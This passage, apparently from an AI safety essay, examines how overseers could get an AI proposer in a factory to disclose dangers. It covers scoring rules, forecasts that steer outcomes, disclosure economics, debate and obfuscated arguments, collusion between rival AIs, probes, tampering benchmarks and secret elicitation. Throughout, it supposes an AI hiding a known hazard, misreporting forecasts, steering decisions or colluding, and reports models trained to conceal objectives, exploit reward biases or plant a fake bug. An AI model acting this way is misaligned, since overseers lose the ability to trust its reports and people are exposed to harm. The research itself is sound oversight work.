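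The managers could instead randomise which plans they test, running a few rejected ones on an empty rig and weighting those scores. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies this kind of weighting to learning agents in simulation, where a bad action only lowers the reward. A rig works fairly well for testing seals and vapour, but not for testing a plan whose danger lies in how the public or a whole power grid would react.

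### Paying the proposer in shares

The managers might give up on forecasts for rejected plans, ask only for a recommendation and a prediction of its outcome, and always follow the recommendation. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which payments make an expert honest in this arrangement.

Let $y$ now be the utility the managers actually get, $\mu$ the expected utility of the recommended plan according to the expert, and $\hat\mu$ the figure that the expert reports. Leaving aside edge cases and any private evidence the managers may hold, a payment $S$ is proper exactly when it has the form

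$$S(\hat\mu,y)=F(\hat\mu)+f(\hat\mu)\,(y-\hat\mu),$$

where $F$ is a convex function, meaning that it curves upwards or is straight, and $f$ is its slope, which is never negative. The expert's expected payment is $F(\hat\mu)+f(\hat\mu)(\mu-\hat\mu)$. This is the height, at $\mu$, of the line that touches the curve at $\hat\mu$. A convex curve never dips below such a line, so the expert can't do better than $F(\mu)$, which it gets by reporting $\hat\mu=\mu$. Because the slope is never negative, $F(\mu)$ doesn't fall as $\mu$ rises, so recommending the best plan is also optimal.

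Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret the payment as shares in the managers' project. Each share pays one unit for each unit of utility, and the price rises with the number bought. An expert buys until the next share costs more than they think it is worth, which reveals their valuation.

Their theorem shows that a proper payment cannot strictly reward honesty about any feature of the recommended plan's outcome except its average value. Suppose the managers count each harmful plan as a loss of 1,000 units. Plan A is then worth $100-8=92$ on average, while plan B is worth $130-200=-70$, so a proposer with shares recommends plan A. But a plan with an output of 192 and a 10% risk is also worth 92. The proposer has no reason to reveal which kind of plan it has recommended, and the managers can't use the figure 92 to enforce their 1% limit on risk.

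The expert's reward has to follow the principal's utility, because an expert rewarded for any other feature of the outcome will choose plans for the sake of that feature. In an extreme case from Oesterheld and Conitzer, the best action could lead to any of several outcomes with equal probability, and another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. An expert rewarded under the quadratic rule always recommends the bad action, because its outcome is perfectly predictable. Tying reward to utility also means that no expert may gain when the project goes badly. The factory's original reward does not follow the managers' utility, because it gives the proposer a share in output, but the managers want output without injuries.

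A hard limit on harm causes a further difficulty, because no scoring rule can make a single expert always agree with managers who impose one. Chen and colleagues prove that a payment can align an expert's recommendations with a decision maker's preferences only if some convex function represents those preferences. Such a decision maker never prefers an even mixture of two prospects to both of them, but the managers sometimes do. Plan A has an output of 100 and a risk of 0.8%. The managers would reject a second plan with an output of 200 and a risk of 1.1%. A third plan, whose outcomes are an even mixture of the first two, has an output of 150 and a risk of 0.95%. It passes, and the managers prefer it to both. The managers must therefore either replace the limit with a penalty that rises with harm, or keep the limit as a separate check and accept that the proposer's pay doesn't quite match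 it.

Boeken and colleagues found a way to get a little more information. If the managers know that any two plans differ in expected utility by more than $\Delta$, they can add a bonus for accuracy worth at most $\Delta$. The bonus is too small to change the recommendation, but it makes honesty about the chosen plan strictly best. Such a gap between plans seems realistic for a yes-or-no decision about a risky operation. But a proposer that searches through thousands of plans will usually find several that are almost equally good, and then $\Delta$ is close to zero.

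Shares also require the managers to write down what they want, including how bad each kind of harm is. Hudson points out that this is often difficult, and that the approach can fail when an outcome changes what the decision maker values or whether they can report it honestly. The reward from a share depends on recorded utility, so missing records cause the same problem as before.

### Forecasts that change what happens

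A forecast may influence an outcome even if it doesn't change which plan runs. If the staff hear that an order will probably be late, they may stop hurrying. Oesterheld and colleagues describe such cases with a function $f$, where $f(r)$ is the true probability once the forecaster reports $r$. An honest forecast is a *fixed point*, where $f(r)=r$, and there may be several. In their example of a bank whose customers read forecasts of a bank run, 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points.

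Proper scoring rules generally don't lead to fixed points. Suppose a forecast of $r$ makes the chance that the order is late $f(r)=0.24+0.2r$. The only honest forecast is 30%, with an expected quadratic loss of 0.21. But a report of about 23% lowers the true probability to about 29% and the expected loss to 0.207. Near the fixed point, a small move lowers the expected loss because the accuracy penalty grows with the square of the error, while the gain from a more predictable outcome grows in proportion to the move. If forecasts of delay made the staff work harder, with $f(r)=0.36-0.2r$, the best report would exaggerate the risk, at about 33%.

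Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. How much this matters depends on how strongly forecasts influence outcomes. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and random linear influences, the typical distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth was 0.08 to 0.10. A forecast that is 7 percentage points too high on one outcome and 7 too low on another has a distance of 0.10. With two outcomes and a known limit on the influence, a scoring rule can be designed to keep the error as small as desired. But the stakes become extremely uneven, so that an error near 67% might cost millions of dollars and the same error near 50% a few cents. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

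In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) likewise finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation. The paper constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits.

The managers can remove some of the influence by asking for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of harm if plan B runs. In an epidemic example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of many infections leads to distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few leads to no distancing and many infections, so every unconditional forecast is wrong. Separate forecasts for distancing and no distancing can both be right. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, but it again lets the forecaster gain by steering that decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about how forecasts lead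 to decisions, ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee honesty even about the option people choose. Some designs add competition between forecasters to remove the incentive to steer.

### A reward in training and a payment afterwards

These results all describe a forecaster whose goal is to maximize its score, but a trained network may not have that goal. During training, an algorithm uses the score to adjust the network, and after training there may be no score.

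If $w>5.1V$ during training, false reports score worse on average than honest ones in cases like plan B, so training pushes the network towards honesty. For this to work, training must include such cases and record the harm correctly. Only a simulation can include a disaster that would end the training, and a simulation built from the checking model would leave out the seal. Once the proposer is trained, a promise by the managers to deduct $5.1V$ for each unit of loss has an effect only if the proposer cares about the deduction.

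The training method also determines whether the incentive to steer outcomes has any effect. Oesterheld and colleagues consider procedures that improve a forecast while treating the outcomes as fixed, then collect new outcomes and repeat. These procedures never reward the forecaster for changing the world, and under suitable conditions the forecasts settle at a fixed point. Training on old factory logs is similar because new forecasts can't change the outcomes the logs record. A forecaster trained only on logs has also never been rewarded for getting a plan approved.

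Hudson lists several ways steering could still arise. The network may have learned to search for reports that score well. Developers may keep whichever of many systems performs best, and so select for steering that no single training step rewarded. A system trained on historical data may keep pursuing accuracy after people start acting on its forecasts. Or developers may build powerful systems by a method other than step-by-step adjustment. Which of these applies to a given system is an empirical question that the theorems don't settle.

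The factory's proposer learned from rewards for output, so it may have come to want output itself. Deductions would then matter to it only if they affected future output, for example because the managers replace proposers with poor scores. It would have a reason to forecast honestly on most plans, where a lie gains little, and to lie only when a plan is valuable enough to justify the risk of replacement.

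## Can suspicion of silence, or a rival AI, force disclosure?

A penalty for bad forecasts doesn't apply to facts the proposer never mentions. The managers could instead assume the worst about anything the proposer leaves out. Economists have worked out when this suspicion makes people volunteer bad news, and when a competitor is needed to reveal it.

### How silence gives a secret away

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He can withhold any of it but can't misstate it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law punishes false advertising. The better the buyer thinks the product is, the more they buy. Milgrom proves that the salesman ends up hiding nothing that matters to the buyer, and credits Sanford Grossman, who also published a version in 1981, with essentially the same argument.

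Suppose a proposer has one of four plans, which the managers consider equally likely. The plans' true risks of harm are 0.3%, 0.7%, 1.1% and 1.5%, and the proposer can choose whether to prove its plan's risk. Setting aside the 1% limit for now, suppose also that the managers let a plan run for more hours the safer they think it is.

If proposers never offered proof, the managers would assume the average risk, 0.9%. A proposer with a 0.3% or 0.7% plan does better by proving its figure. Once those proposers do so, silence must mean 1.1% or 1.5%, so the managers assume 1.3%. The proposer with the 1.1% plan then gains by proving its figure too. Only the 1.5% plan is left, and the managers can work out its risk from the silence.

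Vague claims don't help the salesman either. If he says his product "meets or exceeds" a standard, a suspicious buyer assumes the product only just meets it.

The argument is weaker when the 1% limit applies again. If the managers assume 0.9% for a silent plan, the plan passes, so proposers with safe plans have no reason to prove anything, and the 1.1% and 1.5% plans pass too. Proposers gain only by getting under the limit, whereas Milgrom's buyer rewards every small improvement. The managers can avoid this problem by rejecting every plan that comes without proof. The two safe plans then pass and the other two fail, but a proposer whose plan fails can submit a different one without ever explaining what was wrong with the first.

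### What the proposer can prove

All of this assumes that the proposer can prove a plan's risk is low, which takes hundreds of accident-free runs on a test rig. Even if the risk of an accident is only 0.3% per run, the chance of at least one accident in 250 runs is more than half.

A bigger difficulty is that a proposer with a safe plan can't prove that it knows of no danger. A proposer that knows about the seal could prove the danger by cooling a spare seal until it cracks, but it doesn't want to. Milgrom acknowledges that his model lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." The managers can't verify that statement, so both proposers stay silent and the managers learn nothing new from the silence.

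They can then only go by what they believed before. If they think there is a 2% chance that the proposer knows of something that raises the risk of plan B from 0.5% to 20%, they estimate the risk at 0.89%, and the plan passes. If they think the chance is 5%, they estimate the risk at about 1.5%, and the plan does not pass. This suspicion blocks either every plan that looks like plan B or none of them.

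Suspicion of silence also works only when the managers know which question the proposer has failed to answer. Milgrom's buyer knows how many pieces of data the salesman has, so he can tell when some are missing. The managers can see when the proposer leaves a line of their form blank, but the form has no line for the seal, so a proposer can hide what it knows about the seal and still hand in a complete form. If the managers assumed the worst about every subject missing from the form, they would never approve anything.

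Asking an open question brings back the problem of having too much to read. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman can then report the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Reviewers with time for twenty facts might hear about new pumps and recent inspections. They could rightly infer that the unreported facts are less reassuring, but that would also be true of a safe plan.

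### When the proposer may not know

Even if the managers ask the right question, the proposer may not know the answer. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this possibility lets someone who does know stay silent and plausibly appear not to.

Go back to the four plans, but suppose that the proposer has a test result for its plan only 20% of the time. It can show a result, but it can't prove that it has none. If the result is 0.3% or 0.7%, the proposer shows it. If the result is 1.1% or 1.5%, the proposer keeps quiet and looks like the many proposers that have nothing to show, whose plans carry an average risk of 0.9%. The managers' estimate for a silent proposer is

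$$\frac{0.80\times0.9\%+0.05\times1.1\%+0.05\times1.5\%}{0.90}\approx0.94\%.$$

That is under the limit, so silent plans pass, although one silent proposer in nine is hiding a result that would have stopped its plan. Silent plans stop passing only when more than 40% of proposers have a result.

The managers can therefore make the proposer's silence more suspicious by reducing the chance that it doesn't know. They could order the tests themselves, or keep a log of every test the proposer runs. But this proposer learned about the seal from manuals and accident reports during training, not from a test, and a list of what a network has read doesn't show what it learned.

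### A rival that wants the danger known

The managers could bring in a second AI and reward it for finding dangers in the proposer's plans. If plan B is dangerous, the rival has an incentive to tell them, and it can crack a seal in front of them, which is the kind of evidence available.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a decision maker who knows which facts matter and what each party wants may not need competition between the parties, because suspicion of silence is enough to force disclosure. Without that knowledge, competition is not enough in general. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the decision maker's need to know the subject in advance. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for full disclosure is that some party must want the truth known, whatever it turns out to be.

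A rival AI has to gain from exposing the danger, and competing for the same contract doesn't guarantee that. If both proposers' plans run the line cold, neither gains by mentioning the seal. The managers should also reward only reports of dangers that an inspection confirms, since a false report can block a competitor's safe plan.

A rival's silence can be useful evidence, unlike the proposer's. Suppose the rival would find and report a hidden danger in plan B 70% of the time if there were one. For the managers who think there is a 5% chance of such a danger, the rival's silence lowers that chance to about 1.6% and their estimate of the plan's risk from about 1.5% to 0.8%, which gives them a reason to approve it. This result depends on the 70% figure, which will be far too high if the rival has never read about seals.

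### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Competition can also help when a forecaster steers the managers towards predictable plans. Hudson proposes giving each forecaster its accuracy score minus the average score of the others. These adjusted scores always add up to zero.

With the late order, a lone forecaster gained by cutting its forecast for the night shift from 50% to 20%, so that the managers chose the more predictable weekend shift. With an honest rival, the easier prediction helps both forecasters equally, so neither gains an edge by steering the managers towards it. Under Hudson's basic rule, the lie also fails to change the managers' choice, because they judge each plan by the most favourable forecast it gets, and the rival still gives the night shift 50%. The liar then does worse than the rival by $(0.5-0.2)^2=0.09$ on average.

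Hudson proves that when two or more forecasters are scored this way, in every equilibrium the managers choose the plan they would choose if they knew the truth, and the forecasts for that plan are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. Honesty about the plans that don't run has no effect on the forecasters' scores.

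The managers would have trouble applying this to forecasts of harm. If they believe the most favourable forecast, they will run plan B on the proposer's forecast of 0.5% even when the rival forecasts 20%. Hudson's proof needs the plan to run, because the rival earns its reward when the proposer's forecast then scores badly. But the harm bound uses the most alarming forecast, so the rival's 20% would stop the plan and neither forecast would be scored. Both systems could then report 1% for plan B, and neither would improve its score by telling the truth. The managers would have to settle such disagreements on a test rig and reward the rival there.

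The theorem also assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If only the proposer knows about the seal, it again gains from getting plan B approved, as it did when the managers rewarded improvements on the checking model's forecast. Hudson leaves unequal information as an open problem. In toy experiments with eight actions and eight outcomes, zero-sum scoring prevented steering, and also reduced it in networks that had already learned it. The scoring still worked when the two forecasts differed slightly, but both came from the same network. Forecasts from a system that has read about the seal and one that hasn't may differ much more.

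### Letting the rival explain itself

The managers can't tell from a forecast of 20% what to look at. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, either a human or a weaker AI, and training rewards the winner. The rival could claim that plan B will leak. If the proposer denies it, the rival could point to the seal, and the proposer might reply that the seal can withstand the cold. The judge then has only that small question to settle, and can do so by putting a spare seal in a freezer.

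*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from software. One system writes a large change to a program and the other looks for flaws in it. Their argument narrows from the whole change to one function, then to which version of a library the company is running. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

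A rival AI can force disclosure if it can locate the flaw, but *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a rival often can't. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

One illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody has factored. Standard tests show that it has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factors below some number $X$ and none above $X$. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. If the debate moves on to one half, the dishonest debater splits that range in two as well.

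In the factory example, suppose the rival gets its 20% from patterns in thousands of accident reports and doesn't know which part fails. The proposer gives a thousand-step argument that plan B is safe, with one step for each part of the plant. Every step is correct except the one about the seal. A judge who checks twenty steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. The rival can only say that there is probably a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest rival could say the same about a correct argument for plan A.

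Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors, or robust enough to hold up despite a few of them. They think many important decisions have no such argument behind them. An expert may be right to be 90% confident because of long experience, but be unable to break that confidence down into steps a layperson can check.

### Putting a probability on each step

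Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol that does not ask the rival to find the error. A *prover* splits its claim into a few smaller ones, and an *estimator* gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and says which. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a question that a person can answer. The prover's reward grows with the size of the error it has correctly pointed out, and the estimator loses the same amount.

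Suppose the proposer, as prover, splits "plan B is safe" into ten claims about different areas of the plant. The rival, as estimator, doesn't know where the fault is, so it gives each area a 2% chance of containing it, which adds up to its overall estimate of 20%. If the proposer can't locate the fault either, it can't reliably show that any of these figures is wrong. This lets the rival use knowledge that it couldn't turn into an ordinary argument.

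A proposer that does know about the seal could point out that nine of the areas are safe. The theory deals with this by letting the estimator use the prover's abilities when computing probabilities. The estimator can then give figures that the prover, on average, can't distinguish from the truth. This can take a lot of computation, because the proven bound grows with $2^{3q}$ for $q$ claims per round. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

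An estimator that is too doubtful is also a problem for an honest prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be *stable*, meaning that if each claim has probability at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong, for some fixed number $\rho$. In their example, the argument is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Here $\rho$ is 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority.

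Safety arguments often do badly on this measure. If plan B is safe only when all ten areas are sound, and each has a 0.5% chance of a fault, the total risk can reach 5%. If harm instead requires three barriers to fail together, such as a seal, an extractor fan and a gas alarm that stops the line, and each has a 0.5% chance of failing, the total risk is at most 0.5%, even if they always fail at the same time. The protocol would therefore favour plants with backups, which seems a good bias.

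If an honest prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even if the claim is true. The guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't need stability. A later version of the paper corrected a definition of stability that had made the main theorem wrong. The result is still theoretical and assumes that training reaches the equilibrium.

### How well judges do

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested simpler debates in experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with the wrong general belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. Hearing from one AI that argued for a single answer didn't help.

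That is a real improvement, but 58% is still low for a choice between two answers. A jury with weighted votes reached 65%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a set-up closer to the factory's. One AI proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models they tried, mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to rely on its objections without checking them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The pattern is tentative because they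 tried only five combinations, but it suggests that a single written objection from a well-informed rival would give the managers most of the benefit of a debate, provided that somebody checks the objection by inspecting the seal.

Neither experiment trained its debaters to win. Carro and colleagues review other experiments that did, and the results were mixed. Debate training reduced one kind of cheating, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, but debaters in another experiment learned to exploit the judge. There is some evidence that honesty gives a debater an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, but it used subjective questions with no correct answer.

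Less hostile formats may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average and slightly worsened those of stronger judges. The managers might well be weak judges of the plant. But they would be relying on two AI systems to reach an agreement, and the systems might agree not to mention the seal.

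### Would the two systems collude?

The proposer and its rival compete for the managers' reward, but they may also share another goal, such as more output or less supervision. The rival could keep quiet about the seal today if it expects the same favour when the roles are reversed. Zero-sum scoring doesn't protect against this, because the scores always add up to zero and the managers can't reduce the pair's combined score, however badly both of them lie.

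Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long argued for dividing work among many specialised AI systems, thinks that collusion even among superintelligent systems is fragile under conditions that developers could quite naturally arrange. One reason is that a conspiracy fails as soon as one member reveals it. If each of twenty critics independently has a 90% chance of going along with the proposer and staying silent, the chance that all twenty stay silent is about 12%.

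Dalrymple finds Drexler's case convincing for large ensembles but thinks they need careful design. In an unconstrained two-player game such as debate, he expects collusion to become nearly certain as the systems become more superintelligent.

Much of this dispute depends on whether the critics decide independently. Twenty copies of the same model might all make the same choice, in which case the chance that they all stay silent is still 90%. But copies are the easiest way to get a rival that knows what the proposer knows. Hudson's theorem assumes such a rival, and the managers need one if anyone is to mention the seal. The managers could instead train critics separately, from different starting models but on the same manuals and logs. That would cost more, and some of the critics might never learn about the seal.

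Dalrymple thinks AI systems that only speed up proof search have very little opportunity to coordinate. But faster proofs don't add the seal to the checking model.

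## Can the knowledge be read from inside the proposer, or candour trained into it?

If the proposer predicts that plan B will hurt someone, its network computes that prediction somewhere, whatever it tells the managers. Engineers who run the network on their own machines can record every number it produces and try to read the prediction from those numbers. They can also train the proposer to be candid. Researchers have tried both approaches on language models, and so far asking the model in well-chosen ways has mostly worked better than reading its internal numbers.

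### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every *token* (roughly a word) as a list of thousands of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these activations and estimates whether some statement is true. The usual kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

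$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. Engineers choose $w$ and $b$ to fit examples whose answers they know, and they leave the network unchanged.

The managers could build a probe for leaks from several hundred plans that have already run on the test rig. They would record the proposer's activations as it reads each plan and label the plan by whether vapour escaped. Then they would apply the probe to plan B.

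The probe works only if, by the layer and token it reads, the proposer has computed whether plan B leaks and represents the answer in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. The proposer must also represent leaks in the same way for plan B as for the training plans. And the probe must have learned to detect leaks, rather than something that always accompanied leaks in training.

Suppose one activation is +1 if the proposer predicts a leak and −1 if it doesn't. Another is +1 if the proposer predicts that the sensor will report a leak, and −1 otherwise. The sensor was right in every training run, so the two activations always matched. Any pair of weights that adds up to 4 then fits the training runs equally well, but the pairs give very different answers about a leak that the sensor misses:

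| Weight on leak | Weight on sensor | Estimate, ordinary leak | Estimate, leak the sensor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% |

The top row acts like the direct translator and the bottom row like the human simulator. Engineers usually add a penalty on the squares of the weights, which selects the middle row. If the network represents the sensor's reading with numbers twice as large, the same penalty makes the probe rely more on the sensor, and the estimate for the missed leak falls to about 8%. A probe therefore tends to pick up the signal that the network represents most strongly, among those that fit the labels. The managers can break this tie by including some runs with a broken sensor and a second gauge, but they first have to realise that the sensor might break.

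### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and co-authors tried to find such a probe without any human labels, which would also keep human mistakes out of it. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, takes a list of yes-or-no questions and writes each one out twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no". One version must be true and the other false, so a probe for truth should give them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that add up to one. The search looks for weights that minimise

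$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 100%, and the second penalises a probe that assigns 50% to everything. Probabilities of 90% and 20% give a loss of 0.05, while two probabilities of 50% give 0.25. Before the search, the researchers remove the average difference between the "yes" and "no" versions so that the probe can't just detect which word each version contains.

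Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were about 4% more accurate on average than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate when a misleading prompt made the models answer wrongly.

But *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), the main critique of the method, proved that features other than truth pass the same consistency test. For example, a probe could answer "true" to the "yes" version of every question that mentions a city and to the "no" version of every other question. Its probabilities for the two versions would always add up to one, and its loss would be zero. When the researchers added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt, the search tended to find a probe that detected which word had been added instead of which answer was correct.

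*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the failure to how prominent different features are. Removing the average difference takes out the most prominent feature, the wording of "yes" and "no". The method then treats the next most prominent feature as knowledge, but it may be something else, such as what the sensor will show in the factory.

### Models that are wrong on cue

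To test probes, researchers need a model that has the right answer but gives a wrong one. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and co-authors trained models on twelve sets of questions to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on prompts without "Bob" and tested them on prompts that included it.

Researchers usually report results like these as an *AUROC*, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the AUROC that the models lost when Bob appeared, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. If a model scored 1 without Bob and 0.5 with him, recovering 89% would mean a score of about 0.95.

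*Split Personality Training* (2026) likewise cites these models as evidence that probes can recover correct answers when the output is wrong. This is encouraging for the managers, because it shows that a probe trained on honest cases can work on dishonest ones. But these models already had the right answers when researchers taught them the errors, and the name "Bob" marked exactly where the errors would occur. In a later comparison, described below, on models that lie for various reasons, probes did worse than asking the model whether its statement was true.

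### A diamond in a Python list

Roger and co-authors made a laboratory version of the SmartVault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). The vault is a list in a short program and starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. The program then prints the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and a description of the contents. In one example, the protector has rewritten the functions for shine and description so that they always indicate a diamond. The robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

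The benchmark starts from a model that can predict these measurements accurately, like the vault's predictor. A detector has to distinguish *real positives*, where the diamond is still there, from *fake positives*, where the measurements only make it look that way. It trains on 5,000 trusted programs, built from 29 simple templates that never produce fake positives, and 20,000 untrusted programs, which can also use 76 harder templates. One in ten of the untrusted programs is a fake positive, but the training data doesn't mark which ones.

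A detector trained in the obvious way may learn only whether all the measurements will look good. A model trained on the true labels does the task easily, so the difficulty is learning the right thing without them. Roger and colleagues tried methods that beat simple baselines on most of their four datasets but didn't reach the highest possible performance.

Another dataset consists of stories in which an AI has to earn a set profit and sometimes deceives an auditor instead. GPT-4 wrote the stories and also judged whether the AI would really earn the money, so a detector scores well by agreeing with GPT-4. In the vault dataset, the researchers know for certain where the diamond is because they wrote all the tricks. For the same reason, the dataset lacks the kind of attack that most worried Christiano and colleagues, one that no person understands.

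### Secrets that models were trained to keep

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and co-authors looked for secrets without using examples of the right answer. They trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gives hints about a secret word but never says it, another follows an instruction written in a simple code, and a third answers questions as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model acts as the auditor. It knows what kind of secret to look for and has to guess it from one question, the model's reply and whatever the method being tested finds. The baseline is an auditor that sees only the question and the reply.

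The best methods didn't need access to the network's internals. In one, called *prefilling*, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. In a variant, the model continued the user's side of the conversation. When the questions were directly about the secret, these methods raised the auditor's success rate above 90% for the coded instruction and for the user's gender. They worked much less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language helped noticeably.

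Reading the model's internal activations helped less. One method, the *logit lens*, converts the activations of a middle layer into words as if the network had already finished. Another uses a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into features that people can label. These methods generally beat the baseline, except for the secret word when the questions were direct. The same readouts from a model without the secret mostly gave no benefit, so the signal came from the secret. But a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret in its activations, and these methods can't recover it in that case.

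The experiment also showed how easily researchers can make a planted secret too easy to find. The same group's *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) had reported that both kinds of method worked on a model with a secret word. In a draft of the later experiment, the training data for that model included no unrelated conversations, so its activations became biased towards the secret and the internal methods worked unrealistically well. The researchers then added at least ten unrelated examples for every one that taught the secret.

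The managers could prefill the proposer's answer with "The part most likely to fail under plan B is" and let it finish the sentence. This takes very little effort, so they should try it. But a language model will complete almost any sentence with something plausible, and a proposer that detects the prefill could name the wrong part. The managers should treat the answer as a reason to inspect the part it names, not as a forecast that the part will fail.

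### Training one model to explain another

The managers might get more than a single word by asking questions about the activations. Karvonen, Chua and co-authors trained language models to answer such questions in *Activation Oracles* (2025). An activation oracle takes another model's activations and a question in ordinary language, and answers the question. In one example, a suspect model plays the secret-word game with the word "tree". The oracle reads its activations and reveals both the game and the word.

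Even oracles trained on a narrow set of tasks generalised fairly well to quite different ones, and more varied training data consistently improved them. On all four main tests, the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods of reading a model's internals.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies a problem with such tests. An oracle may use the activations only to reconstruct the text that the other model was reading, and then answer from that text. In the factory example, the oracle could recover the wording of plan B, decide for itself that the plan looks safe, and report this as the proposer's prediction. The managers would then be relying on the oracle's own judgment, even though it may never have learned about the seal.

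The 2026 paper also finds faults in a standard training dataset and in the task of predicting the surrounding text. Its partial remedies include better training conversations and using activations from several layers at once. According to the paper, the largest gains are likely to come from a better training task that needs no labels. The managers could check for text reconstruction by giving the oracle activations from two proposers that read the same plan, only one of which had learned about cold seals. If the oracle gave the same answers for both, it would probably be basing them on its own reading of the plan.

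### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and co-authors at Anthropic described a way to read a network without asking it a specific question. Their *Jacobian lens*, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, lists the words that a model's current state makes it more likely to say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate how much a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ changes the activations of the final layer, at the same token or a later one. They average this over a thousand prompts:

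$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ and then applying the network's usual last step produces a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out what the model could put into words in general, rather than what it outputs in one context.

To test whether the lens finds what a model can report, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the representation of each concept into a part the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. Swapping it for the readable part of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

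The lens also showed things the model left unsaid. In one test, a model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to plant a fake one. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it began to describe the planted bug, before its text contained any word about deception. In another test, a model ignored false search results without comment, and the lens showed "fake" and "injection" while the model was reading them.

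Gurnee and colleagues then tried the lens on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this. Gurnee's team looked for "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of each response. Both appeared consistently, even on prompts unrelated to either. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and they didn't appear in the misaligned model when the team used the logit lens instead.

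The lens is the most promising of the internal methods for the factory, because nobody has to know what to look for. If "seal" or "crack" appeared while the proposer was writing plan B, the managers would have a name for the missing variable, but not a probability. A word can also appear because the proposer has considered a danger and ruled it out. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that fit into a single token.

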